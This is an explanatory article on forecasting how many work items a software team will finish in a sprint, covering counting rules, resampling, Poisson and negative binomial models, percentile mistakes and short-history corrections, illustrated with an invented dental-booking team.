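# Forecasting how many work items a software team will finish in a sprint

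## What is counted when a team counts finished work?

Many software teams work in sprints, which are short periods of fixed length, and choose at the start of each one what they will try to finish. A team can forecast how many work items it will finish in a sprint using only the number it finished in each past sprint, and can state the forecast as a range of outcomes with a probability for each. But the number of finished items depends on what the team counts as one item and when it counts an item as finished, and teams differ on both.

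The fixed period is usually called a sprint. The term comes from Scrum, a framework for organising the work of small teams. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) limits a sprint to one month and has each one start as soon as the last one ends. According to Vizdos in *Scrum Guide Revisions*, the November 2020 version was still the official one in November 2026.

An invented team of six people maintains the booking system of a group of dental clinics and works in two-week sprints. One member, the product owner, keeps the backlog, an ordered list of unfinished work items. A work item is a separately tracked piece of work, such as a bug fix or a user story, which describes a feature from the user's side ("a patient can cancel an appointment online"). At the start of a sprint, the team selects items from the backlog and then moves their cards across a board whose columns mark the stages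 of the work. A written Definition of Done sets the quality an item must reach to count as finished. Under Schwaber and Sutherland's rules, an item that falls short goes back to the backlog. In its last ten sprints, the team finished 7, 9, 5, 8, 11, 6, 8, 4, 9 and 8 items.

### The four flow metrics

The standard vocabulary for such counts comes from Kanban, a way of managing work as a flow of items through a series of stages. Kanban Guides' *History* lists editions of its guide from July 2020, December 2020 and May 2025, along with an open adaptation of the last one from July 2025. Kanban Guides' *The Kanban Guide* (2025) requires teams to track four metrics:

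- **Throughput** is the number of work items finished per unit of time.
- **Work in progress** is the number of items started but not finished.
- **Cycle time** is the time that elapses between an item's start and its finish.
- **Work item age** is the time that has elapsed since an unfinished item started.

If the dental team starts an item on 3 March and finishes it on 10 March, its cycle time is seven days. On 7 March, the item has an age of four days and no cycle time yet.

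Throughput measured over one sprint is the number of items the team finishes, so it is the metric needed to forecast that number. Each finished item counts as one, whether it is a large feature or a one-line correction. Work in progress and age describe unfinished items, so they are not what the team is forecasting, but halfway through a sprint they can show that the count will come in low. Cycle time measures how long a single item takes rather than how many items are finished, although Little's law relates its long-run average to those of throughput and work in progress.

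### Story points, velocity and a short history

Many teams measure a sprint in story points instead. A story point is a unit in a team's relative estimate of size or effort, so a four-point item should take about twice the work of a two-point item. Velocity is the total points for the items the team finished in the sprint. In an example from Agile Alliance, an association of agile practitioners, a team starts stories A and B, at two points each, and story C, at three. At the end of the sprint, A and B are complete and C is 80% complete. The team's throughput is two items and its velocity is four points, because C doesn't count until it is done. If the team finishes C in the next sprint, all three points count toward that sprint, so its velocity overstates the work done in it.

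Story points began as estimates in days. In Extreme Programming, an early agile method, teams estimated each story in "ideal days", the time two programmers would need if nobody interrupted them. As Jeffries recalls, they then multiplied by a "load factor" of about three to get real days. Stakeholders could not see why a day's work kept taking three days, so the teams started calling ideal days "points". Jeffries says he may have suggested the name, and is sorry now if he did. Around 2000, velocity replaced the load factor. Shore, who worked through the change, describes velocity in *Pair-Hours vs. Points* as just the number of ideal hours a team can do in an iteration, the Extreme Programming word for a sprint. Velocity came with a forecasting rule called Yesterday's Weather, which XP123 describes as using the points finished in the last iteration as the estimate for the next. Agile Alliance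 dates Scrum teams' adoption of velocity to 2002, though Schwaber and Sutherland's current Scrum guide mentions neither velocity nor story points.

Forecasting from plain counts developed separately. Kanban for office and software work grew mostly out of one team at the company Corbis in 2006. In 2011 Troy Magennis published *Forecasting and Simulating Software Development Projects*, which covers modelling Kanban and Scrum projects by Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random drawing of possible futures. Daniel Vacanti's *Actionable Agile Metrics for Predictability* followed in 2015, and a post on the blog xprocess that year combined Magennis's spreadsheets with Vacanti's measures. Vacanti (2018) brought the counts into Scrum with *The Kanban Guide for Scrum Teams*, which he developed with the training organisation Scrum.org. The guide has the same four metrics and recommends past throughput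 as a way to gauge a team's capacity for the next sprint. Flow metrics have since entered general project management. The Project Management Institute's new edition of its *Agile Practice Guide* covers them in practical terms, and Griffiths (2026), in *What's New in the Agile Practice Guide*, describes its advice on measurement as moving past counts of output towards flow, outcomes and value. A sprint count measures output, so it doesn't show whether anyone wanted the finished items.

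### How the rules change the number

Kanban Guides let each team define when an item starts and finishes, and allow more than one finishing point, so the team chooses which column on its board marks an item as finished. Carignan (2020), in *Where to Measure Throughput in the Sprint Backlog*, recommends counting an item when the team's own work on it ends. For a team that releases its own software almost daily, that is at release. Where another group handles releases, or where testing and training come later, he would count the item as it leaves code review. If releases happen once a quarter, a count of released items would be zero in most sprints and very large in one, making it almost useless for measuring the team's pace.

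A reader of Carignan's post objected that the business may still reject an item after the handover, and that an item delivers very little value until it is in production. Carignan answered that a manager could measure the whole path while the team measures its own part. Kanban Guides' *Open Guide to Kanban* (2025) allows both, because a team may define several pairs of start and finish points and keep a separate throughput for each. Keeping two counts causes no problems as long as nobody mixes them in one history.

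According to Microsoft's *Scrum key concepts*, some teams track bugs on the backlog next to features, and others track them as tasks in support of a feature. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's tracking tool, bugs appear in the velocity chart if the team treats them like requirements. Subtasks can affect the count even more, because developers often break an item into pieces of a day or less, and a team that counted the pieces could record six items when it had finished one feature. Kanban Guides define work items as units of value, which is a good reason to leave subtasks out, since a single subtask is seldom useful on its own.

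Teams also need a rule for items that span two sprints. The simplest is to count an item in the sprint in which the team finishes it, regardless of when work began. Shore and Warden (2021), in *AoAD2 Practice*, use a stricter rule and count only stories that the team both started and completely finished in the same iteration. They discard an unfinished story and write a new one for the remaining work. The two rules often give the same item count, because the replacement story still adds one when the team finishes it. They give different point totals, because the replacement has a smaller estimate, while a story carried over whole keeps its full estimate.

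Software can also apply a rule that the team never chose. Microsoft's *View and configure team velocity* defines "completed" items as those finished before the sprint's end, including any added after it started, and classes items finished later as "completed late". A setting in the current version allows a grace period, so an item closed on the Tuesday after a sprint need not count as late. According to Microsoft's *Team velocity*, only the figure for planned work is a historical snapshot, and the other figures reflect the present state of each item. Reopening an old item can therefore lower the count for a sprint that closed months ago. A team can keep a stable history by recording the count on the day the sprint ends.

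An item that the product owner cancels halfway has not met the Definition of Done, so it should not count as finished. Teams still count it when their board puts every closed item in one column, whatever the reason for closing it.

The dental team's tenth sprint, which had thirteen cards on the board, shows how much these choices can change the count. The team counts an item when it is released, includes bug fixes, counts a reopened item only the first time, and ignores cancelled work. Suppose a second team looked at the same board but counted a card each time it passed review or was closed, and treated bugs as tasks.

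| Cards on the board in sprint 10 | Cards | Team's own rules | Second set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories started and released in the sprint | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Story still in development when sprint 9 ended, now released | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bug fixes released | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stories past review, waiting for release | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Story released in sprint 9, reopened and released again | 1 | 0 | 1 |
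| Story cancelled halfway and closed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Story still in development | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **8** | **10** |

The two sets of rules disagree about six of the thirteen cards, but their totals differ by only two because most of the disagreements cancel out. They might not cancel out in another sprint. The two stories waiting for release will enter the team's own count in sprint 11, so the choice of column mainly shifts items from one sprint to the next. The treatment of bugs and cancelled work, however, changes the total permanently. Either set of rules can support a forecast, provided that the team applied the same set to every past sprint and uses it to count the coming one.

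### What the average hides

The ten counts add up to 75, an average of 7.5 items per sprint. If the team had rounded this up and planned for eight items each sprint, it would have fallen short in four of the ten. *Notes on Velocity*, from a collection of Scrum patterns, similarly warns that a team planning in points should expect to finish everything only half the time if it fills its sprint to its average velocity. Half is a rule of thumb, and the exact share depends on how the counts are distributed around their mean. Here two poor sprints, of four and five items, pull the mean below the median.

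The average also doesn't show how much a team's counts vary from sprint to sprint. A team that alternated between seven and eight items would have the same mean of 7.5 as the dental team and could rely on finishing seven every time, while the dental team fell short of seven in three sprints. Carignan (2020), in *Throughput-Driven Sprint Planning*, describes an imaginary team that averages five items a week and so takes about ten into a two-week sprint, although its weekly counts range from two to ten. He lets the team adjust the figure for holidays and for unusually small or large items, but none of this shows how likely the team is to finish all ten.

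Shore and Warden reject averaging and plan from the last iteration alone. If the dental team had planned each sprint at the previous sprint's count, it would have met the plan in five of the nine sprints that had a predecessor. Shore and Warden's full method should do better, because it keeps slack in the plan and raises the number only slowly after a bad iteration. But one past count, like an average, is a single number with no probability attached.

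### Forecast, target and commitment

A forecast describes what will probably happen, a target is a result somebody wants, and a commitment is a promise to make something happen. For the dental team, "we have roughly a 60% chance of finishing eight or more" is a forecast that assumes the next sprint will resemble the last ten. "The clinics need ten items this time" is a target. "By the end of the sprint patients will be able to cancel online" is a commitment, though it doesn't specify a number of items.

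Scrum makes a similar distinction between commitment and forecast. The developers commit to the Sprint Goal, the single objective of the sprint, while Schwaber and Sutherland use "forecast" for how much the team can complete. The scope may change during the sprint as long as the goal still holds. Carignan, however, has met many teams whose organisations ask them to commit to everything they select. *Notes on Velocity* compares a sprint forecast to a weather forecast, where 77°F is an informed guess and not a target. Agile Alliance goes further and treats velocity as a measurement made after the fact, which can help with planning but is neither a budget nor a forecast.

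The distinction matters for the data as well as for good relations with the clinics. The dental team has finished ten or more items once in ten sprints. If a manager makes ten the target, the team may work late, skip tests, or adopt the second set of rules, under which ten items on a board count as finished instead of eight. Any of these would make the record a worse basis for the next forecast. Shore and Warden describe a project manager who wanted to add a few days to the start of an iteration so he could show his own manager a more impressive number. The team could not keep up the pace in the next iteration, which was the normal length.

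## How do past counts become a forecast for the next sprint?

The dental team finished eight or more items in six of its last ten sprints, so its forecast chance of doing so in the next sprint is 60%. Repeating this count for every other number of items gives the full forecast distribution. A team can also build the distribution by drawing past weeks or days at random, or by using a formula that needs only its average. For the dental team, all three methods give the same cautious figure of five items, but their estimates of the chance of finishing eight or more differ by about twelve percentage points.

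### Counting the past sprints directly

The ten counts, from lowest to highest, are 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 11. To find the chance of finishing at least a given number of items, the team divides the number of sprints that reached it by ten. Nine sprints reached five, so the chance of at least five is 90%. The chance is 80% for six, 70% for seven and 60% for eight. It drops to 30% for nine because the team finished exactly eight items in three of the sprints.

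The 85% forecast is the largest number of items that the team has at least an 85% chance of finishing. The team has an 80% chance of finishing at least six items and a 90% chance of finishing at least five, so its 85% forecast is five. These chances are calculated from ten sprints, so they come in steps of ten percentage points and none is exactly 85%.

This forecast needs no simulation. A program that drew one of the ten sprints at random, thousands of times, would get a four in about 10% of the draws and an eight in about 30%, the same proportions as in the team's data. *Monte Python Simulation*, an essay critical of how software projects use random simulation, makes a similar point about a warehouse. A planner may have to simulate delivery times before the warehouse opens, but can replace the simulated curve with a real one once deliveries begin. A team with ten finished sprints already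 has real data.

The essay also argues that a probability means little for an event that happens only once, such as a particular project. This objection has less force for sprints, because a team with two-week sprints runs about 26 a year and can check whether it reaches its 85% forecast in about 85% of them. The essay accepts forecasting feature throughput from historical data as a legitimate use of the method.

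The main weakness of direct counting is that it treats any result outside the record as impossible. For the dental team, it puts the chance of finishing at least four items at 100% and the chance of finishing twelve at zero. The team could still finish only three items in a bad sprint, even though it hasn't in the last ten.

### Drawing past weeks at random

The team also knows how many items it finished in each week:

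| Sprint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Second week | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **9** | **5** | **8** | **11** | **6** | **8** | **4** | **9** | **8** |

Resampling builds possible future sprints out of these shorter periods. The procedure has six steps:

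1. List the number of items finished in each past period of one short length, such as a week or a working day. Include the periods with zero.
2. Work out how many such periods the coming sprint contains.
3. Draw that many counts from the list at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
4. Add up the counts to get one possible total for the sprint.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times and keep every total.
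6. For each number of items, divide the runs that reached it by all the runs. The result is the chance of finishing at least that many.

Mountain Goat Software's *Simulating a Project by Resampling Velocity* explains the draw with slips of paper in a bag. The team writes each past result on its own slip, so a result that occurred twice gets two slips. It then pulls out a slip, notes the number and puts the slip back. If the dental team didn't put slips back, it could never simulate a sprint with two weeks as bad as its single worst week. A spreadsheet can do the same. *Monte Carlo Planning Improves Decision Making* (de la Maza, 2017) describes a version in which one function picks a random sprint number and another looks up that sprint's result.

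The past counts must cover the same kind of period as the periods being forecast. *Thrivve Partners Monte Carlo 'How Many' Forecasting* (Brown, 2025) documents a tool that draws from daily counts, and its example probably gets this wrong. The example uses fifteen daily counts, all between two and seven, to make an 85% forecast for 27 October to 31 December 2025. The result is 275 items, which is about what such counts produce over all 65 calendar days. But fifteen days without a zero are probably working days, and the forecast period has only 47 weekdays. Drawing 47 days would give about 200 items.

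The exact answer for the dental team is easy to work out. The twenty weeks contain one 0, one 1, one 2, four 3s, six 4s, six 5s and one 6. Either draw can be any of the twenty weeks, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 equally likely ordered pairs. Only one pair totals twelve, because the 6 must be drawn twice. Twelve pairs total eleven, because the 6 can combine with any of the six 5s in either order. Thirty-seven pairs total four or less, so the other 363, or 91%, total at least five. Counted the same way, the chance is 83% for at least six items, 72% for at least seven and 57% for at least eight. The 85% forecast is again five, though six now falls short of 85% by only about two points.

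The new combinations also fill gaps in the sprint record. The team has never finished exactly ten items, but 48 of the 400 pairs total ten. Sixteen pairs, or 4%, total three or less, which would have a probability of zero under direct counting. This method requires the team to assume that the weeks are interchangeable and that one week's count has no bearing on the next, even though the team finished more items in the second week of every sprint.

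### What more runs can and can't add

Forecasting tools seldom list every combination, and instead use Monte Carlo simulation to report the share of random runs that reached each number. Statisticians call drawing with replacement from a set of data the bootstrap. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) distinguishes an exhaustive version, which goes through every possible sample, from a random version that approximates it. Using thousands of runs brings the approximation closer to the exhaustive answer.

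If the exact probability is p and the program makes r runs, the simulated share typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/r). For the dental team's chance of finishing at least six items, p is 0.8275, so the typical error is 2.7 percentage points with 200 runs, 1.2 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000.

These errors can matter when a count's share is close to the chosen level, as it is for six here. With 200 runs, the simulated share for six has about a 23% chance of reaching 85%, which would make the tool forecast six instead of five. With 1,000 runs that chance is about 3%, and with 10,000 it is negligible. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 runs for routine use, and Brown's tool does 10,000 by default. Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 1,000 were enough for most intervals. Hesterberg asks for more because computers have become faster and because two people who analyse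 the same data should not get noticeably different answers.

An example in De la Maza's article shows how inaccurate a simulation can be with too few runs. Two teams work in parallel, each with a velocity anywhere between 80 and 120 points per sprint, and each has to finish 575 points in six sprints. The business then has a 95% chance of accepting the work within a week. From twenty runs, he reports about a 45% chance of finishing everything on time, but an exact calculation from his stated inputs gives about 62%. With twenty runs, a typical error is eleven percentage points, so a gap this large is not very surprising.

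More runs can't add information about the team. As Hesterberg explains, extra resamples reduce the random variation in the result but leave its centre, spread and shape essentially unchanged. A million runs on the dental team's record would still use only twenty weeks of data. If those weeks were unusually good, the forecast will be too high however long the program runs, and with a history this short that error can easily be larger than the simulation error. 55 Degrees' *Monte Carlo*, the manual for a forecasting tool called ActionableAgile, describes a button that keeps adding runs until the user stops it, and says that this doesn't often change the range of likely outcomes much.

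A program can often calculate the forecast exactly instead of simulating it. If the dental team drew ten working days from a record of 100, there would be 100 to the tenth power possible sequences, too many to list. But the program could work out the exact distribution of the total for two days, combine it with the counts for a third day, and continue until it reached ten. De la Maza concedes that his simplest example, one team over six sprints, also has an exact solution. Simulation is most useful when the forecast includes further rules, such as the approval step in his two-team example, and deriving a formula would take longer than running the simulation.

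### When a team needs to resample

The weekly draws changed the dental team's forecast very little for an ordinary two-week sprint, but they become necessary when the coming period differs from those on record.

Suppose the next sprint lasts three weeks. The team has no three-week sprints to count, but it can combine three weekly draws, which gives 8,000 equally likely triples. The total is at least nine items in 86% of them and at least ten in 77%, so the 85% forecast is nine. Multiplying the two-week forecast of five by 1.5 would give 7.5, which is too low because good and bad weeks partly cancel out over a longer period.

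The same happens over several sprints. If the team draws two of its ten sprint totals and adds them, the sum is at least twelve in 90% of the pairs and at least thirteen in 81%. The 85% forecast for two sprints is therefore twelve items, rather than the ten you would get by doubling the one-sprint forecast of five. Over longer periods, the range narrows relative to the total. Mountain Goat Software resampled 26 past velocities to forecast ten sprints and got an average of 240 points with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of only 12. The chance of completing 250 points, just 4% more than the average, was about 20%.

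A team can also use resampling to forecast in the middle of a sprint. Suppose the dental team has finished two items after one week of sprint 11. One more weekly draw gives at least three items in 17 of 20 cases, or 85%, so the forecast for the whole sprint is still five (two plus three). 55 Degrees recommends forecasting from today's date and repeating the forecast often. It advises against a start date in the past, because the simulated total then includes work the team has already finished.

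Days off need a similar adjustment. If a public holiday removes one working day, a team that resamples days can draw nine instead of ten. When only some people are away, the number of days stays the same but the team's capacity falls. For this case, ActionableAgile can multiply throughput by a chosen factor, and 55 Degrees suggest 0.5 for a team of four with two members on holiday. Scaling this way gives a sensible average but probably too narrow a range. If the dental team halves its resampled two-week totals, the average is 3.75 items and the standard deviation is about 1.0. Single weeks from its record have the same average but a standard deviation of about 1.4. Smaller totals usually vary more relative to their average, and halving every total doesn't reproduce that.

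### Fitting a count model

A team can also replace its list of counts with a formula. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a fixed period if they happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. It needs only the average, m. The probability of exactly k items is

P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). For the dental team, m is 7.5. The probability of zero items is e^(−7.5), or about 0.0006, and each later probability is the one before it multiplied by 7.5/k. The probabilities of zero to four items add up to 0.13, so the chance of at least five is 87%. The chance of at least eight is 48%.

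| At least | Sprints counted directly | Weeks resampled | Poisson, mean 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 items | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| 5 items | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| 6 items | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| 7 items | 70% | 72% | 62% |
| 8 items | 60% | 57% | 48% |
| 9 items | 30% | 35% | 34% |
| 10 items | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| 11 items | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| 12 items | 0% | under 1% | 8% |

The 85% forecast is five items in every column. The Poisson column falls more gradually than the others because the formula assumes more variation than the team's record contains. Its chances are lower for the middle counts and higher for ten or more.

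The dispersion index, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean, measures this difference. To find the variance, the team squares each sprint's distance from the mean of 7.5, adds up the squares to get 38.5, and divides by nine, one less than the number of sprints. The variance is about 4.28, and dividing it by 7.5 gives an index of about 0.57. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so its index is 1.

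An index well below 1 means that even the Poisson distribution is too wide. This could easily happen to a team of fixed size that takes on a similar amount of work every sprint, since its items don't finish independently. But ten sprints are weak evidence, because a team whose counts followed a Poisson distribution would show an index of 0.57 or lower by chance in about 18% of ten-sprint records. If the dental team's index stays low as its record grows, the team has good reason to prefer its own counts to the Poisson formula. Narrower distributions exist, such as the binomial, but fitting one to ten counts would help the team very little.

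When the index is above 1, the Poisson is too narrow and the negative binomial distribution usually fits better. It has the same average m and a second number, r, which sets the extra variation. Its variance is m + m²/r, so its index is 1 + m/r. The probability of zero items is (r/(r + m))^r, and the probability of k items is the probability of k − 1 items multiplied by (r + k − 1)/k and by m/(r + m). As r grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson. The extra variation can come from changes in the team's rate between sprints, for instance because people are sometimes away. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont, who compared forecasting methods for slow-selling goods, describe the Poisson as a widely used benchmark and the negative binomial as a popular extension of it.

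Chi2Fit's *Forecasting*, a worked example for a statistical software library, fits a Poisson distribution to 23 two-week counts that range from 1 to 12. Their dispersion index is about 1.4. The team finished ten or more items in three of the 23 periods, or 13%, whereas the chance of doing so in a period is 5% under a Poisson with the same average and 8% under a negative binomial with an r of about 13. The 85% forecast is still three items with either formula and with direct counting. The consulting firm Xebia uses the same 23 counts in an article on forecasting without estimates, but feeds them into a spreadsheet by Troy Magennis instead of fitting a formula. Xebia argues that the counts already reflect the size of the requests, the team's dependencies and its way of working, so nobody has to model these separately.

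According to Chi2Fit, the Poisson formula estimates the team's rate more precisely, makes the forecast less variable, and gives a reasonable chance to counts the team has never seen. But this precision is only justified if the formula suits the team, and the library's own data suggest that it often doesn't. Chi2Fit's *Throughput* applies the formula to six example teams, using only the most recent stretch in which each team's rate appears steady. Even within these stretches, the dispersion indexes are between 2.2 and 4.9. For the first team, the Poisson forecast of the next six periods has a standard deviation of about 18 items, while the variation in the team's own counts implies about 31. A forecast from the formula would therefore look far more certain than it should.

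Most of these teams finish around 50 items or more per period, which helps explain the high indexes. If a team's underlying rate varies by 20% from sprint to sprint, the index is about 1.3 at an average of 7.5 items but 3 at an average of 50. The Poisson distribution is therefore safer for a small team than for a large department.

A very high index can also mean that the history combines different situations. In Chi2Fit's *Backlog Forecasting*, twenty counts run from 12 to 78 and have an index of about 11. The team's rate had changed several times, so the Poisson fits all twenty counts extremely badly but fits the latest six well. A negative binomial could match the spread of all twenty, but it would describe a mixture of old and new rates, and the team needs a forecast based on its current rate.

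### Why a normal curve fits small counts poorly

Some tools use the normal distribution, or bell curve. Grew's *Monte Carlo Simulation for Scrum Team Planning and Forecasting* offers a free online tool that fits one to a team's throughput or velocity and simulates from it. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* explains that the curve is wrong in principle for counts because it allows fractions, such as 2.43 items, and negative numbers. Forecasters use it anyway because the mathematics is convenient and the error is often tiny when counts are large.

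A normal curve gives fractional answers, which cause trouble when counts are small. With the dental team's mean of 7.5 and standard deviation of 2.07, the curve puts 85% of its probability above 5.36 items. The forecast has to be a whole number, and the curve doesn't show whether to round down to five, which the team reached in 90% of sprints, or up to six, which it reached in 80%. The chance of finishing at least eight items is 40% if "eight" begins at 8.0 on the curve, but 50% if it begins at 7.5, halfway between seven and eight. Statisticians prefer the halfway point, and with it the curve comes reasonably close to the team's record for most counts. However, the team finished at least eight items in 60% of sprints, and the curve still gives 50% because a symmetrical curve always puts half its probability above the mean.

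Negative draws from a normal curve hardly matter when the average is 7.5 items, but they do matter when a tool simulates single days. The dental team finishes an average of 0.75 items per working day. If its daily counts vary as much as a Poisson distribution would, a normal curve with the same mean and variance puts 19% of its probability below zero. A tool that turned those negative draws into zeros would raise the average and make the forecast too optimistic.

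*Count data and intermittent demand* finds little difference between the normal and Poisson distributions at about 20 units per period. *Time series of counts*, from another forecasting textbook, gives a more cautious threshold, stating that the distinction has no perceivable effect if the smallest count is at least 100. Most single teams finish far fewer than 100 items in a sprint.

A popular shortcut also assumes a normal distribution. Black Swan Farming's *How to do a really basic forecast* subtracts one standard deviation from the average, giving a number that normally distributed throughput would exceed about 84% of the time. The page warns that real throughput isn't normal and suggests treating the result as roughly 70% confidence. For the dental team, the shortcut gives 5.4 items. That is close to the right answer, but sorting ten numbers is less work than calculating a standard deviation,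 and it gives a whole number that the team has reached in a known share of past sprints.

### How to read the 85% forecast

An 85% forecast of five means the team has at least an 85% chance of finishing five or more items. It doesn't mean that five is the expected result. The dental team finished exactly five items in only one of ten sprints and more than five in eight. The 85% level is a convention, and the same distribution gives a count for any other level.

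The most common mistake is to look up the wrong percentile. About 85% of a set of counts are at or below its 85th percentile. A team that wants to be 85% confident of finishing at least a certain number of items needs the 15th percentile instead, because only about 15% of the outcomes fall below it. In the dental team's resampled weeks, the 15th percentile is five items and the 85th is ten, so if the team promised ten items "with 85% confidence", it would have about a 15% chance of delivering them. Brown's documentation explicitly pairs 85% confidence with the 15th percentile.

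The confusion probably comes from forecasts of completion dates, where the 85th percentile is correct. Magennis (2019), in *Forecasting Using Data*, samples past throughput at random to simulate many possible finish dates for a backlog, then picks the date by which 85% of the simulated projects are done. More confidence requires a later date in that kind of forecast, but a smaller count when the period is fixed and the number of items is unknown.

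Forecasting tools don't always label percentiles clearly. The help page of Businessmap, a project management tool, gives an example with an 85% probability of finishing 121 items, and refers readers who want more certainty to the "95% percentile", where the number is 103. A lower number is correct for higher certainty, but 103 is the 5th percentile of the simulated counts. 55 Degrees avoids the problem by explaining that an 85% line at 26 items means an 85% likelihood of finishing "26 items or more" by the target date.

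The same mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet. If the dental team enters its ten counts in Excel and uses the PERCENTILE function with 0.85, the result is 9, which the team reached in only three sprints. Using 0.15 gives 5.35, because the function interpolates between neighbouring counts. The team should round this down to 5.

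## How much history does the forecast need?

Counting, resampling and the Poisson formula all gave the dental team a forecast of five items, and all three assumed that its ten sprints fully describe how the team works. A short record is a sample, so the forecast should be more cautious than the record suggests. An 85% forecast needs at least six comparable sprints, unless you assume something about how the counts are distributed. Ten to twenty are better, as long as the oldest still reflect how the team works.

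### Two sources of uncertainty

Sprints vary, so even a team with a thousand sprints on record can't know how many items it will finish in the next one. A team with ten also has too little data to know that variation precisely. Its true average may not be 7.5, and it could probably have a worse sprint than any so far.

Plain resampling accounts for only the first uncertainty, because it can't produce a period better or worse than any on record. Even with weekly draws, no simulated week can exceed six items, the most the dental team finished in any recorded week.

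The standard error of the average measures the second problem. Dividing the standard deviation of 2.07 by √10 gives 0.65, so the team's long-run average could easily be 6.9 or 8.1. Splitting the sprints into weeks doesn't help much. It gives twenty counts instead of ten, but the error is 0.66 items per sprint because the record covers the same twenty weeks.

The statistician R. A. Fisher combined the two uncertainties in 1935, in a formula that Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, use as their first example. For n past counts with average m and standard deviation s, the range for the next one is

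m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the square root accounts for variation in the next sprint's count, and the 1/n for uncertainty about the average. The multiplier t comes from a table and is larger when there are fewer sprints, because s is uncertain too. A team with three sprints of history needs a 95% range about 2.5 times as wide as it would if it knew its average and standard deviation exactly. With ten sprints the range is 21% wider, and with nineteen it is 10% wider. These figures assume a normal distribution, so they are only a rough guide when a team finishes few items per sprint.

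### How far to trust the lowest past count

A team can also allow for a short record without assuming any distribution. If the n past counts and the next sprint's count are all different, and every order of them is equally likely, the next sprint's count has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. It therefore falls within the range of the past counts with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), and reaches at least their minimum with probability n/(n + 1).

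For an 85% forecast, n/(n + 1) must be at least 0.85. Five sprints give 83% and six give 86%, so the team needs at least six sprints to use its lowest past count as the forecast. A 90% forecast needs nine sprints and a 95% forecast needs nineteen. With a longer record, the team can forecast a higher count than its lowest, since the next sprint reaches the k-th lowest past count with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

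| Past sprints | Next count within their range | Next count at least their minimum | Highest past count that supports an 85% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 75% | none |
| 5 | 67% | 83% | none |
| 6 | 71% | 86% | lowest |
| 10 | 82% | 91% | lowest |
| 13 | 86% | 93% | second lowest |
| 20 | 90% | 95% | third lowest |
| 30 | 94% | 97% | fourth lowest |

Under this rule, the dental team's 85% forecast is four items, its lowest count, which it has at least a 91% chance of reaching. Its chance of reaching five, its second-lowest count, is at least 82%, whereas direct counting put it at 90%. The rule's pessimism is limited. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) shows that, once ties are broken, a forecast built this way exceeds the chosen probability by at most 1/(n + 1), which is nine percentage points for ten sprints.

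The condition that every order is equally likely is called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that it is weaker than independence. Suppose a team works at a steady but unknown rate. To an observer, a run of high counts suggests a high rate and so makes another high count more likely, which means the counts are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because high counts are equally likely at every point in the sequence. If a team is steadily speeding up, its counts are not exchangeable, because the latest count is more likely to be the highest than the lowest.

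Real counts often tie. The dental team, for example, has finished exactly eight items three times. The probabilities in the table would be exact if the team broke ties at random, but the team counts a sprint that equals the minimum as having reached it, so the true probability can only be higher. If counts follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 7.5, the next one reaches the minimum of ten past counts 94% of the time instead of 91%, and falls within their range 87% of the time instead of 82%. It reaches the second-lowest count 86% of the time. Under that assumption, five is still a reasonable 85% forecast for the dental team, and four is safer when falling short would have serious consequences.

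Shafer and Vovk stress that a figure like 86% describes the method before anyone sees the data, not each forecast it produces. Suppose many teams forecast from the lowest of six sprints. Their forecasts would succeed about 86% of the time overall, but some teams would have had six lucky sprints and set their minimum too high. If there were no ties, about 38% of the teams would have a true chance of success below 85%, and 12% would have one below 70%. With ten sprints these shares fall to 20% and 3%, which is a good reason to keep collecting data after the sixth.

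### Starting from a belief about the rate

A team with a short record can instead use a Bayesian forecast. The team states what it believes about its average number of items per sprint before it sees any data, then revises that belief after each sprint. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a gamma distribution is a convenient way to express the belief. This is a curve over positive numbers with two settings, a and b, and an average of a/b. The starting values are equivalent to having already seen the team finish a items in b sprints. After each sprint, the team adds the number of items it finished to a and adds 1 to b.

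The forecast for the next sprint is then a negative binomial distribution with mean m = a/b and r = a. Its variance is m × (1 + 1/b). The 1/b term comes from uncertainty about the rate and shrinks as the team completes more sprints.

Suppose the dental team had begun with a belief equivalent to having seen one sprint with eight finished items, so that a is 8 and b is 1. Its first three sprints produced 7, 9 and 5 items, which raises a to 8 + 21 = 29 and b to 1 + 3 = 4, and the average becomes 29/4 = 7.25. After all ten sprints, a is 83 and b is 11, which gives an average of 7.55.

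| At least | Before the first sprint | After 3 sprints | After 10 sprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 items | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| 5 items | 81% | 82% | 86% |
| 6 items | 71% | 70% | 75% |
| 7 items | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| 8 items | 50% | 43% | 48% |
| 10 items | 31% | 22% | 24% |
| **85% forecast** | **4** | **4** | **5** |

The gamma forecast differs most from direct counting after three sprints. All three sprints had reached five items, so direct counting would have put the chance of at least five at 100%. The gamma forecast gives 82%, and the minimum rule guarantees only 75%. Six of the next seven sprints reached five.

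The starting belief affects the forecast less as the team completes more sprints. If the team had started with an optimistic belief of twelve items in one sprint, its forecast after three sprints would have been five instead of four. After ten sprints, both starting beliefs give a forecast of five.

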